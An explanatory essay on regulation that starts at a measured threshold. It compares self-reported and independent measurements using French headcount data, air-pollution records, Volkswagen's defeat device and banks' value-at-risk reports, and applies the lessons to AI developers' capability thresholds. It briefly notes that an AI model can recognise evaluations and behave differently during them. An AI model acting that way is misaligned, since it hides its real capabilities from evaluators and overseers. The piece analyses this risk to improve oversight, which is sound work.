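# Self-reported and independently measured indicators in regulation that starts at a threshold

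## Rules that start when a number is crossed, and who measures the number

Some rules apply only once a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A French company must have an elected staff council when it reaches 50 employees, and an American state must plan pollution cuts where its air fails a federal standard. The party that does the measuring is often the one that would bear the consequences of crossing the threshold. This old arrangement now matters for artificial intelligence too. Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have written safety policies whose stricter parts apply only when a model reaches a stated ability, and they do most of the measuring themselves. One such ability is speeding up AI research itself, a case of AI-accelerated science, which is research that advances faster because AI systems do part or all of the work.

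A rule's indicator is the quantity it refers to, and its threshold is the value at which obligations begin or change. A trigger consists of an indicator, its threshold, and the obligations that follow when the indicator crosses the threshold. A self-report is a value that the party bound by the rule measures and supplies. An independent measurement comes from someone whom that party does not choose or pay and cannot overrule.

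### A headcount in France and a tripwire for AI

In the French trigger, the indicator is headcount and the threshold is 50. Under the labour code as it stood in 2015, a company that reached 50 employees in any 12 months of the previous three years had to organise the election of a works council, a body that represents the staff. It had to give the three elected members 20 paid hours a month each, and the council a room and a budget of 0.2% of the payroll. It also had to set up a profit-sharing scheme and a health and safety committee. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, put the direct cost of these obligations for a typical firm at tens of thousands of euros.

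The AI version of such a rule is called an "if-then commitment". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to add them. In Karnofsky's example, the "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only in forms that reliably prevent even a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make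 up the trained system, where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. If it can't do both, it should not even keep the model.

Published commitments of this kind are now common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' published policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds.

A pollution limit imposes its costs all at once when a number is crossed, as a trigger does, even though it forbids something rather than starting something. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) describes the American system, in which the EPA sets standards for harmful pollutants, and an area is an "attainment area" if it meets them and a "nonattainment area" if it doesn't. State and local agencies work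 with the EPA to gather the readings, and a small difference in a reading can move an area from one category to the other. Because both kinds of rule impose costs this way, evidence about how people report soot or staff numbers is relevant to AI triggers.

A polluter can often accept a lower true value, at some cost, but a developer sells capability and wants the true value high. The developer therefore has a motive to keep only the reported value low, like the French employer who needs the extra staff.

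### Why regulators accept the party's own number

Often only the firm has the information needed to measure the number. An exact legal headcount in France requires the details of every employment contract in the firm. Askenazy and colleagues point out that neither individual workers nor a union trying to establish itself there can see these details. Even the government's records are incomplete.

The other reason is cost. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) compares two ways of policing a harmful act. Without self-reports, the authority examines people at random and pays for each examination. With self-reports, people who report the act pay a fixed sum equal to the average penalty they could expect if they didn't, and the authority randomly examines only those who reported nothing. Behaviour is the same under both schemes, but the second is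 cheaper because the authority spends nothing on examining people who have already reported themselves. The proof depends on the random examinations, and the optimal chance of examination in the model is never zero, so the result doesn't support self-reports that nobody checks.

Outside measurement of AI models is slow as well as expensive. The ideal test of Karnofsky's tripwire, which nobody can run, would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group. A version with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen is possible, but it takes a lot of money and time. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, supported an extensive laboratory trial and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are ready. An outsider would also need unreleased models, internal records that the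 company regards as trade secrets, and people skilled at getting the best performance from a model, many of whom work for developers.

### Five ways a self-report goes wrong

Only the crudest of these requires anyone to write down a number they know to be wrong.

In the crude form of misreporting, a party knows the true value, or could easily find it out, but reports a different one. For example, a firm with 52 people on its payroll might enter 49 on its tax return.

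Test recognition means that the measured object detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The reading is accurate, but it describes only the object's behaviour during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that recognised the emissions test, are a well-known example. People can produce a similar effect when they know the measurement schedule. Some American air monitors run on a known one-day-in-six schedule, and *Unwatched Pollution*, which uses satellite data, finds that the air is significantly worse on the days when they are off.

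Favourable method choice means picking, among defensible ways to measure, the one that keeps the value on the side of the threshold with fewer obligations. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, an AI model that seems to lack an ability may show it when testers reword the request, train the model a little further or give it more tools. A developer that tests without much effort can therefore report a low value that is accurate for the test it ran.

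Not looking means failing to measure when or where the party expects a bad result. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* finds that an air monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on days when the local government had issued a pollution alert based on its own forecast. The missing samples make average pollution look too low, even though none of the readings is false.

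Rewriting the threshold means changing it as the measured value gets close. This is easiest when the party bound by the rule also wrote it, as is the case for every developer with a voluntary policy. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include provisions for revising them.

That last one can be hard to judge, as Anthropic's policy shows. Until February 2026, the policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The higher was a dramatic acceleration of progress, which Anthropic interpreted as two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace in a single year. The new version keeps only the higher threshold. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had promised a written case at the lower threshold that it had reduced the risks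 to acceptable levels, and that it no longer promises one. They add that the old design gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold with burdensome requirements.

Karnofsky (2026), by then at Anthropic and in charge of the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the highest thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the matching security standard by then without a pause or something close to one. The same post describes risk assessment under "distortive pressure". In Karnofsky's view, the revision corrects design flaws in a policy that was always going to change. A commenter on the post on the forum LessWrong replied that a promise its maker can change at any time is not a commitment. Williams and Freund on balance favor admitting what the company will not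 do, and they note that Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

Whatever the motive, the case fits the definition because the threshold was moved as the value approached it. The change was public and came with reasons, which is better than reporting a false value. But a regulator who had been relying on the old threshold would no longer have it.

### Honest error

Measurement is hard, and a wrong number does not prove bad faith. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form. Only 10% to 20% of firms had declared the same figure. Between 20% and 40% had declared too many employees, which gains them nothing. Some firms with exactly 50 employees had no works council, possibly because managers or staff thought the duty began at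 51.

The share of firms that declare too few employees jumps from about 50% to about 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Understating by one employee becomes more common at a true headcount of 50, by two at 51, by three at 52, and so on. Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern, because honest mistakes would not keep bringing the declared figure to 49.

This identifies deliberate misreporting in a population but gives little evidence about any one firm. If the rate of understatement below the threshold, one half, is a fair guide, roughly five in seven of the firms understating just above it would have done so anyway, and an inspector who treated them all as cheats would be wrong about most of them.

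With AI models, the true value may be unclear. Anthropic switched on stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons advice was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer could decide in good faith either that such a threshold had been crossed or that it had not.

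### When misreporting pays

The economics of law enforcement offers a simple test for deliberate cases. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, start from a party that weighs what it gains from an offence against the penalty it can expect. Let G be the gain from misreporting, p the chance of detection and F the penalty on detection. Misreporting does not pay when

p × F ≥ G

Suppose a developer saves 50 million dollars by reporting a value just below a threshold, and the chance that anyone finds out is 10%. The fine must then be at least 500 million dollars for the expected penalty to match the saving. With a fine of 200 million, the expected penalty is only 20 million, so the developer gains 30 million on average. The necessary fine falls to 250 million if the chance of detection is 20%, and rises to 5 billion if it is 1%.

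The French figures are consistent with this. A wrong headcount on the tax form carries no tax penalty, so F is close to zero and even a small G is enough to make misreporting worthwhile. The payroll declarations cover the same workers, but errors in them bring heavy fines, and they show no distortion at 50. Fines probably don't explain the whole difference, since payroll software produces the declarations automatically and they determine what benefits workers can claim.

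The model leaves out a good deal. Polinsky and Shavell's formula for the best fine divides the harm, rather than the gain, by p, the chance of detection, so $1,000 of harm and a 25% chance of detection give a fine of $4,000. They use harm because they want acts to go ahead when the gain exceeds the harm. There is no need to allow for useful false reports, so here the expected fine should exceed the gain. That is only a minimum, and a report that hides a large danger may deserve a much higher fine.

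Courts also make mistakes. If they let off a fraction a of detected offenders and wrongly punish a fraction b of the innocent parties they examine, the expected penalty falls to (1 − a − b) × p × F. With a at 20% and b at 5%, the fine needed in the example rises from 500 million to about 667 million. Settlements reduce the expected penalty further. A smaller expected penalty is enough to deter a party that dislikes risk. Raising F does not deter a party that already cannot pay it, and in that case only a better chance of detection helps. The employee who fills in the report may not gain from it and cannot pay a fine larger than what he or she owns, which is one argument for prison terms.

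A bigger gap for triggers is that the inequality assumes an offence. A developer that chose a lenient but defensible test, never ran the test, or revised its own voluntary policy may have broken no rule. F is then zero, however good the detection is. Penalties can deter these choices only if the rules specify how and when to measure.

### Bunching

Misreporting around a threshold can leave a statistical trace called bunching, in which reported values pile up just on the less burdensome side, usually with a gap on the other. Headcounts and soot levels vary fairly smoothly when nobody interferes with them, so there should be about as many firms with 49 employees as with 48 or 50. In French tax returns, the number of firms spikes at 49 employees and then drops, but Askenazy and colleagues found a smooth curve in the payroll records. The declared headcount was also the one that mattered in practice,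 since the share of firms with a works council jumps from around 25% to 60% as the declared headcount passes 49 but barely changes when the true headcount does.

China's air data show the same pattern. In the 2000s Chinese cities had targets for "blue-sky days", on which an official pollution index stayed at or below 100. TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* reported that the environmental consultant Steven Andrews counted 52 days just under the cutoff and none just over it in Chengdu in 2007. Chen and colleagues, in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, found a break at 100 in the index values reported across 37 large cities. In the run-up to winning a national "model city" award, cities were less likely to report values just above 100 in the last quarter of the year, when they were close to their target. The index still tracked visibility and satellite readings, so it did carry information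 about the air. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution*, estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days were manipulated, depending on the year.

Bunching can also reflect real changes in behavior. A city may close factories on a bad afternoon and finish the day at 98. In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys (2012) interpret the French spike as firms actually staying at 49 employees to avoid the cost of growing. Other economists, using a similar interpretation, put the cost of the 50-employee rules at 3.4% of France's GDP. The tax data alone could not show whether firms had stopped hiring or were underreporting their employees. Payroll records, a second measurement that employers could not easily manipulate, showed that much of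 the spike came from underreporting on the form.

The method also needs many reported values. France has thousands of firms near the threshold, and a city reports its air quality every day of the year. A dozen developers, each reporting on a handful of models, would not produce enough values for a pile-up to be visible.

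## Volkswagen diesel cars that recognised the emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the American emissions test by a wide margin, so bunching would not have revealed the company's cheating. In 2013 a California state laboratory tested two of the cars for nitrogen oxides, exhaust gases that help to form smog and can trigger asthma attacks. One emitted about half the permitted amount and the other just over a third. On the road, the same two cars emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. Their software detected the test, and Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States before it admitted this in 2015.

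### How a car gets its certificate

A new car model needs a certificate of conformity from the EPA before it can be sold in the United States. The manufacturer produces most of the evidence for the certificate. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) describes the procedure in detail.

The manufacturer sorts its vehicles into test groups that share an engine design and a set of emission controls. It then puts a test car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published second-by-second speed curve while bags collect the exhaust for analysis. The main curve imitates city traffic and takes about 31 minutes to cover 11 miles. Others imitate highway driving, aggressive driving, a hot day with the air conditioning on, and a cold day. The indicator is the mass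 of nitrogen oxides emitted per kilometre, and the threshold for these cars was 0.043 grams.

The application must also list every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design that senses conditions such as temperature, speed or gear and adjusts the emission controls in response. Many of these devices are legitimate, such as those that reduce emission controls while the engine starts or to protect it from damage. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving without such a justification is a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one. But the EPA relies on the manufacturer to disclose which devices a car has.

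The EPA then re-tests some of the cars at its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, choosing some at random and others for a specific reason. If it is satisfied, it issues the certificate. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer has to test customers' cars at 10,000 and 50,000 miles. The EPA also runs its own surveillance tests, on a few dozen vehicles a year according to Yacobucci's 2015 briefing for Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*.

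### How the software recognised the test

Volkswagen has admitted to most of what happened. It pleaded guilty in 2017 under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which includes a long statement of facts that the company accepted as true.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel for the American market, where the limit on nitrogen oxides was about to fall by more than 90%. Their supervisors concluded that they could not meet the new limit with an engine that would attract enough buyers. The engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, for software with one mode for the test and another for the road. Some of them objected. After a briefing on the software in November 2006, a supervisor decided to go ahead with it and told the people in the room, in substance, not to get caught.

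The software needed no special sensor because a modern engine computer already receives data on speed, temperatures, pedal positions and much else. Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the code in *How They Did It* and found that it used conditions such as elapsed time and distance travelled. The test's published speed curve determines how far a car should have gone at each moment, and a car that keeps covering exactly that distance is almost certainly on rollers. If the distance and time stopped matching the curve, the computer switched to the road mode, which weakened the emission controls.

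Running the emissions controls at full strength had drawbacks. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which fills up a filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles under normal load, when the rules required 120,000. The smaller cars had a trap that stores nitrogen oxides for 30 to 300 seconds and then needs several seconds of extra fuel to clear. Larger engines inject a urea solution into the exhaust. Carrying enough urea for normal driving would have meant a bigger tank, a smaller trunk and more frequent servicing, so Audi's 3.0-litre engines injected less of it on the road.

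In 2012 hardware began to fail in some customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, putting too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, because drivers don't turn it during a dynamometer test. A senior supervisor approved this in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the new version in older cars during maintenance and told owners and regulators that it was an improvement.

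Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise the emissions test and pass it without anyone falsifying a laboratory reading. Similarly, nobody has to falsify the results when an AI model detects that it is being tested, though a model can develop this ability without being programmed to.

### The West Virginia study

European researchers had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the European limits on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to use cars sold in America, where limits were stricter, to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It was not looking for cheating when it hired a team at West Virginia University. *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*, a set of slides by team member Thiruvengadam, puts the award at $69,387.

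Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, called the cars only A, B and C. Thiruvengadam's slides identify them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team got the Passat from a private owner and the other two from rental agencies, so no manufacturer could prepare them. It checked all three for fault codes, found none, and fitted each with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust and measures its flow while the car drives.

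The five routes were all in California. One was a 70-kilometre highway trip between Ontario and downtown Los Angeles, and another climbed about 1,000 metres towards Mount Baldy and came back down. The other three ran through the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The Los Angeles city route is close to the one the EPA's city test was originally based on, so it matched the official test about as closely as a public road could.

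Over these routes the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about 10 times the limit. The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. The Passat met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

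Some conditions of the road tests could have raised the two Volkswagens' emissions. The instruments and passengers made the cars 150 to 180 kilograms heavier than their official test weight. Hills raise emissions, and the Jetta's rose further whenever its soot filter was burning itself clean. But the road tests began with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions compared with the laboratory test, which starts cold. When the team ran the portable equipment alongside the California laboratory's own instruments, its reading for the Passat was within about a fifth of theirs on the American city test and about 5% on the European one. The BMW carried even more extra weight and still met the limit on ordinary roads, so a general problem with the method is unlikely.

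The BMW's result on the mountain shows that a car can far exceed the limit on the road without anyone cheating. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Thiruvengadam later stressed that the team had not found a defeat device and that data on three vehicles could not identify one. The study had found a large gap between emissions in the test and on the road, and regulators established the cause.

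### Why the official tests found nothing

According to Yacobucci, neither the manufacturer's tests of customers' cars nor the EPA's surveillance tests indicated a problem. Both used the same standard driving cycles and the same kind of rollers as the certification tests, so the software recognised them too, and running more of them would not have revealed the problem.

The EPA told its auditors that it had missed the device for three reasons. Diesels made up a very small share of American cars and did not seem to need extra attention, Volkswagen had not disclosed the device, and the agency relied on standard test cycles and had no way to detect such software. The second reason is weak, because a company that installs an illegal device is unlikely to disclose it.

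Fox Business' *Audit* reported that outside experts had told the auditors there were no clear red flags. That seems generous, because the European road measurements were already public and the EPA had been finding defeat devices since the 1970s. A 1974 case involved Volkswagen itself, which had failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. In 1998 the government brought cases against Ford, Honda and seven makers of heavy-duty engines. American rules already required heavy vehicles to meet limits in actual use, but had no on-road requirement for cars.

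Making the tests more independent would not have exposed the software. The EPA's re-tests were independent, and so were the California laboratory's tests, which the two Volkswagens passed. Yacobucci adds that the European system relied more on government testing before sale, and it missed the software as well. The West Virginia team succeeded because the software did not recognise that the car was being tested.

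### Sixteen months from publication to admission

Volkswagen employees knew of the results by March 2014, two months before the study came out. They formed a task force to prepare answers for the regulators. In April its members gave a supervisor a presentation that included the possible fines per vehicle. Thiruvengadam's slides quote an internal email from Oliver Schmidt, who was in charge of environmental compliance in the United States: "It should first be decided whether we are honest."

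The supervisors decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, was working with the EPA and asked the company to explain the gap. In October 2014 Volkswagen's staff blamed driving patterns and technical issues. In December the company announced a voluntary recall that would supposedly fix a software problem. The board then tested cars that had been through the recall, found that it had helped only a little, and began asking more specific questions.

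By 2015 the regulators could do more than ask questions, because Volkswagen needed new certificates for its 2016 models and they could refuse to issue them. Their first attempt to use this power failed because it relied on another self-report. In January California told the company that it would not approve the 3.0-litre models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. On 24 March Audi's staff falsely said that the cars did not have it, and California approved them the next day.

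Regulators insisted on an explanation for the 2.0-litre models' emissions that fitted the measurements. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors were still approving a script for concealing the defeat device. The next day, an employee ignored instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. On 3 September, a supervisor formally admitted that the cars had a defeat device, but pretended not to have known about it before.

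The threat to withhold a certificate worked because it reversed the burden of proof. The government would have had to show that Volkswagen had broken the law before fining it, but could withhold a certificate over an unexplained reading alone. Volkswagen would lose sales with every month of delay.

The public learned of the defeat device on 18 September, when the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced allegations covering about 482,000 cars. Some employees had been destroying documents before the announcement. On 2 November the EPA extended its allegations to the 3.0-litre engines. Volkswagen denied the new allegations that day, but less than three weeks later Audi conceded that these engines also had a defeat device.

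### What it cost

Most of the money went to owners and environmental programmes. The amounts below come mainly from Thiruvengadam, and the civil figure is from EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| US criminal fine | $2.8 billion |
| US civil penalties (environmental, customs and financial claims) | $1.5 billion |
| Buybacks and compensation, 2.0-litre cars | up to $10 billion |
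| Fund to offset the pollution, 2.0-litre cars | $2.7 billion |
| Investment in zero-emission vehicles, 2.0-litre cars | $2 billion |
| Owners and environmental programmes, 3.0-litre cars | $1.25 billion |
| US dealers | $1.2 billion |
| **US total** | **about $21.5 billion** |
| German fine (2018) | €1 billion |

The American total is about $36,000 per car. In 1998 Ford paid $7.8 million over defeat devices on 60,000 vans, or $130 per van. In 2006, a manufacturer that looked at past cases and knew the official tests would not find its software had little reason to expect a penalty large enough to deter it.

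The U.S. Department of Justice explained that, to calculate the criminal fine, it first halved its loss estimate to $8.5 billion because either side might have lost at trial. Under the sentencing guidelines, the fine range was two to four times this amount, or $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. Prosecutors took about 20% off the bottom of the range for cooperation, which left $13.7 billion, and then subtracted the $11 billion Volkswagen had already agreed to pay to owners and the pollution fund. This left about $2.7 billion, close to the agreed fine. Volkswagen also had to accept an independent monitor for up to three years.

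Punishing individuals was harder. American prosecutors had indicted six executives and employees by January 2017, but believed five of them were outside the country. They indicted the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018. In Germany, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud in May 2025, almost ten years after the admission. It sentenced one to four and a half years in prison and another to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences.

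### Testing on the road

One week after the public accusation, the EPA told manufacturers that it would start screening for defeat devices. Its "special testing" uses variations on the standard cycles, new cycles, and portable instruments on the road, because a manufacturer can't program a car to recognise a test it has never seen. The Inspector General found that this testing had already caught other manufacturers and considered the controls effective, but also recommended a formal risk assessment and better use of roadside sensors. The road tests served as a screen because the United States still had no on-road limit for cars in 2017, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017).

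Another approach is to read the software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine code for Volkswagen's device. They ran it on 926 versions of the code and flagged 406. They also found a different, timer-based device in a Fiat. But their program looks for a design they already understood, and they understood it partly because confidential technical documents had leaked to car enthusiasts. A regulator would need a legal right to such documents.

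Before the scandal, the European Union had already begun work on making a road test part of vehicle approval. ICCT (2014) analysed road data from 15 diesel cars, and most of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the group drafting the new rules. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass both the laboratory test and a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through city, country and motorway traffic with portable instruments on board.

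The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a tolerance called a conformity factor. For diesel cars the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, so the first factor, 2.1, allowed 168 milligrams on the road. The EU lowered the factor to 1.43 for new models in 2020, and to 1.1, or 88 milligrams, in 2023. Some tolerance is reasonable because portable instruments are less exact than a laboratory. But the West Virginia team found differences between portable and laboratory readings that were far too small to justify a factor of 2.1, which mostly gave manufacturers time to adapt.

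The EU also changed who checks vehicle emissions. Its standards had applied only to newly produced cars, with no surveillance of cars in use. Under Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the previous year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. The maximum fine for a fleet the size of Volkswagen's American one would be €17.7 billion.

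Before these rules, other manufacturers' diesel cars also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an account from the University of Michigan. Many of these manufacturers did not hide their devices, but argued that the law exempted them, for instance because the engine needed protection. This is closer to choosing a favourable method than to Volkswagen's use of secret software.

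Roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded much lower emissions from diesels that had to pass the road test than from those approved shortly before it was introduced. The gap has therefore narrowed considerably for newer cars. It could still reopen under some conditions, because the road test has published limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, so manufacturers know which conditions it does not cover.

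## Banks that calculate their own risk

Regulators can test a car's emissions themselves, but nobody can directly observe how much a bank might lose tomorrow. Large banks estimate this with their own models, and the estimates help determine how much capital regulators make them hold. Capital is funding from a bank's owners rather than from depositors and lenders, so it absorbs losses first. Banks usually find it more expensive than borrowing, which gives them a reason to report low risk.

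Regulators can compare each day's trading profit or loss with the risk estimate the bank made the day before.

### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

The usual measure of risk for a bank's trading portfolio is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the portfolio should stay below with a stated probability over a stated period. In an example from the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?*, a 10-day VaR of $100 million at the 99% level means that the portfolio has a 99% chance of losing less than $100 million over the next 10 days. VaR does not measure how large the losses could be in the remaining 1% of cases.

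A bank can calculate VaR in several ways. In a historical simulation, it applies the price changes of each past day to its current portfolio and finds the loss that the portfolio would have exceeded on only 1% of those days. In a Monte Carlo simulation, it generates many random scenarios from assumptions about how much prices move and how closely they move together. The bank also chooses how many years of data to use, with a minimum of one.

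Under the rules that applied during most of the period researchers have studied, the capital requirement for trading risk was roughly

required capital = k × 10-day VaR

where the VaR is an average over the past 60 trading days and the multiplier k lies between 3 and 4. Banks usually got the 10-day figure by multiplying a one-day figure by the square root of 10, or about 3.16. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million therefore had a 10-day VaR of $31.6 million and needed about $95 million of capital at the lowest multiplier. If it reported $8 million instead, it needed only $76 million.

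### The back-test

The multiplier depends on how often the bank's losses have exceeded its past estimates. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) sets out this check, called a back-test. The committee is a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries write into their own rules. Each quarter, the supervisor counts the exceptions, which are the days among the last 250 on which the bank lost more than its one-day VaR. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

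The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone. The current version, in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, keeps the zones but calls the yellow one amber. Its multipliers are lower because they apply to a different risk measure.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, current rules |
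|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The binomial distribution shows how reliable this test is. If each day has the same chance q of an exception, independently of the other days, the probability of exactly x exceptions in 250 days is

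P(x) = C(250, x) × q^x × (1 − q)^(250 − x)

where C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. For an accurate 99% model, q is 0.01. The chance of no exceptions at all is then 0.99^250, or 8.1%. A model that claims 99% but really covers only 98% of days has a q of 0.02. Adding up the probabilities for each zone gives the following results.

| Days the model really covers | Average exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
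|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank with the 98% model has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. If its gains and losses follow a normal distribution, its VaR is about 12% too low. A bank with an accurate model has about a one-in-nine chance of landing in the yellow zone. If one bank in five had the 98% model and the rest had accurate models, about 45% of the banks in the yellow zone would have accurate models.

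The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision chose three zones because no single threshold could have avoided both kinds of error. A bank in the red zone should get the higher multiplier almost automatically, and may lose permission to use its model. In the yellow zone the multiplier should also rise, unless the bank can show that its model is sound. This puts the burden of proof on the bank, much as the American regulators put it on Volkswagen when they withheld the company's certificates.

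The calculation assumes that exceptions are independent, but in a crisis they cluster, because a model based on calm years will fail on many days in a row. The test also depends on how the bank calculates its daily profit, since fees from customers can hide a trading loss. Banks must therefore also calculate what they would have gained or lost if they had left the previous evening's positions unchanged, and the current rules use the method that gives more exceptions.

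### Whether banks understate their risk

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations of the VaR figures and exceptions that 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe disclosed between 2002 and 2013. Their design relies on the fact that a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100. If exceptions become more common just after a bank's capital has fallen, greater risk-taking can't explain the increase.

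The study compared each bank with its own average and with the other banks in the same quarter, to remove the effects of lasting differences in skill and of shocks that hit every bank. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during the quarter, against an average of 0.54. The study estimated that such a bank reported a VaR about 20% too low. The average capital charge for trading risk in the sample was $1.67 billion in 2008, and 20% of that is more than $300 million.

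Some banks may simply have had models that failed in bad times, when their capital also happened to be low. To separate bad models from bad incentives, Begley and colleagues used the jump at the edge of the yellow zone. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to have no more than four at the end of the year, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank that already has four can expect to enter the yellow zone and face the extra scrutiny whatever it does. It therefore has less reason to avoid further exceptions, although its model is unlikely to be much worse than that of a bank with three.

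Banks with two or three recent exceptions averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter, and banks with four to seven averaged 2.48. This difference is limited evidence of cheating, because only 24 observations fell in the yellow group and exceptions cluster in turbulent markets even when banks report honestly. The link with capital is stronger evidence. Low capital went with a larger increase in exceptions among the yellow banks than among the green ones, and this difference grew as the researchers narrowed the comparison to banks close to the boundary.

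The timing of the exceptions is the most worrying part, because the banks' reports were least informative when regulators most needed them. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, which suggests that they were overstating their risk. The average rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, then fell to 0.15. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, having one standard deviation less equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

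Banks have a stronger incentive to understate their risk in a crisis, because raising new capital is then very expensive. The penalty comes later, when capital may be cheap again. Begley and colleagues point out that models such as Kaplow and Shavell's, in which self-reports and occasional checks work well together, leave out this change in the value of capital between the report and the punishment.

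Loans made jointly by several banks provide another test, because each bank makes its own estimate of the same borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates than other banks lending to the same borrower. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. A borrower's risk shouldn't depend on how much capital the lender has, so the pattern indicates a problem even if the true risk is unknown. The estimates from banks with less capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests they contained less information.

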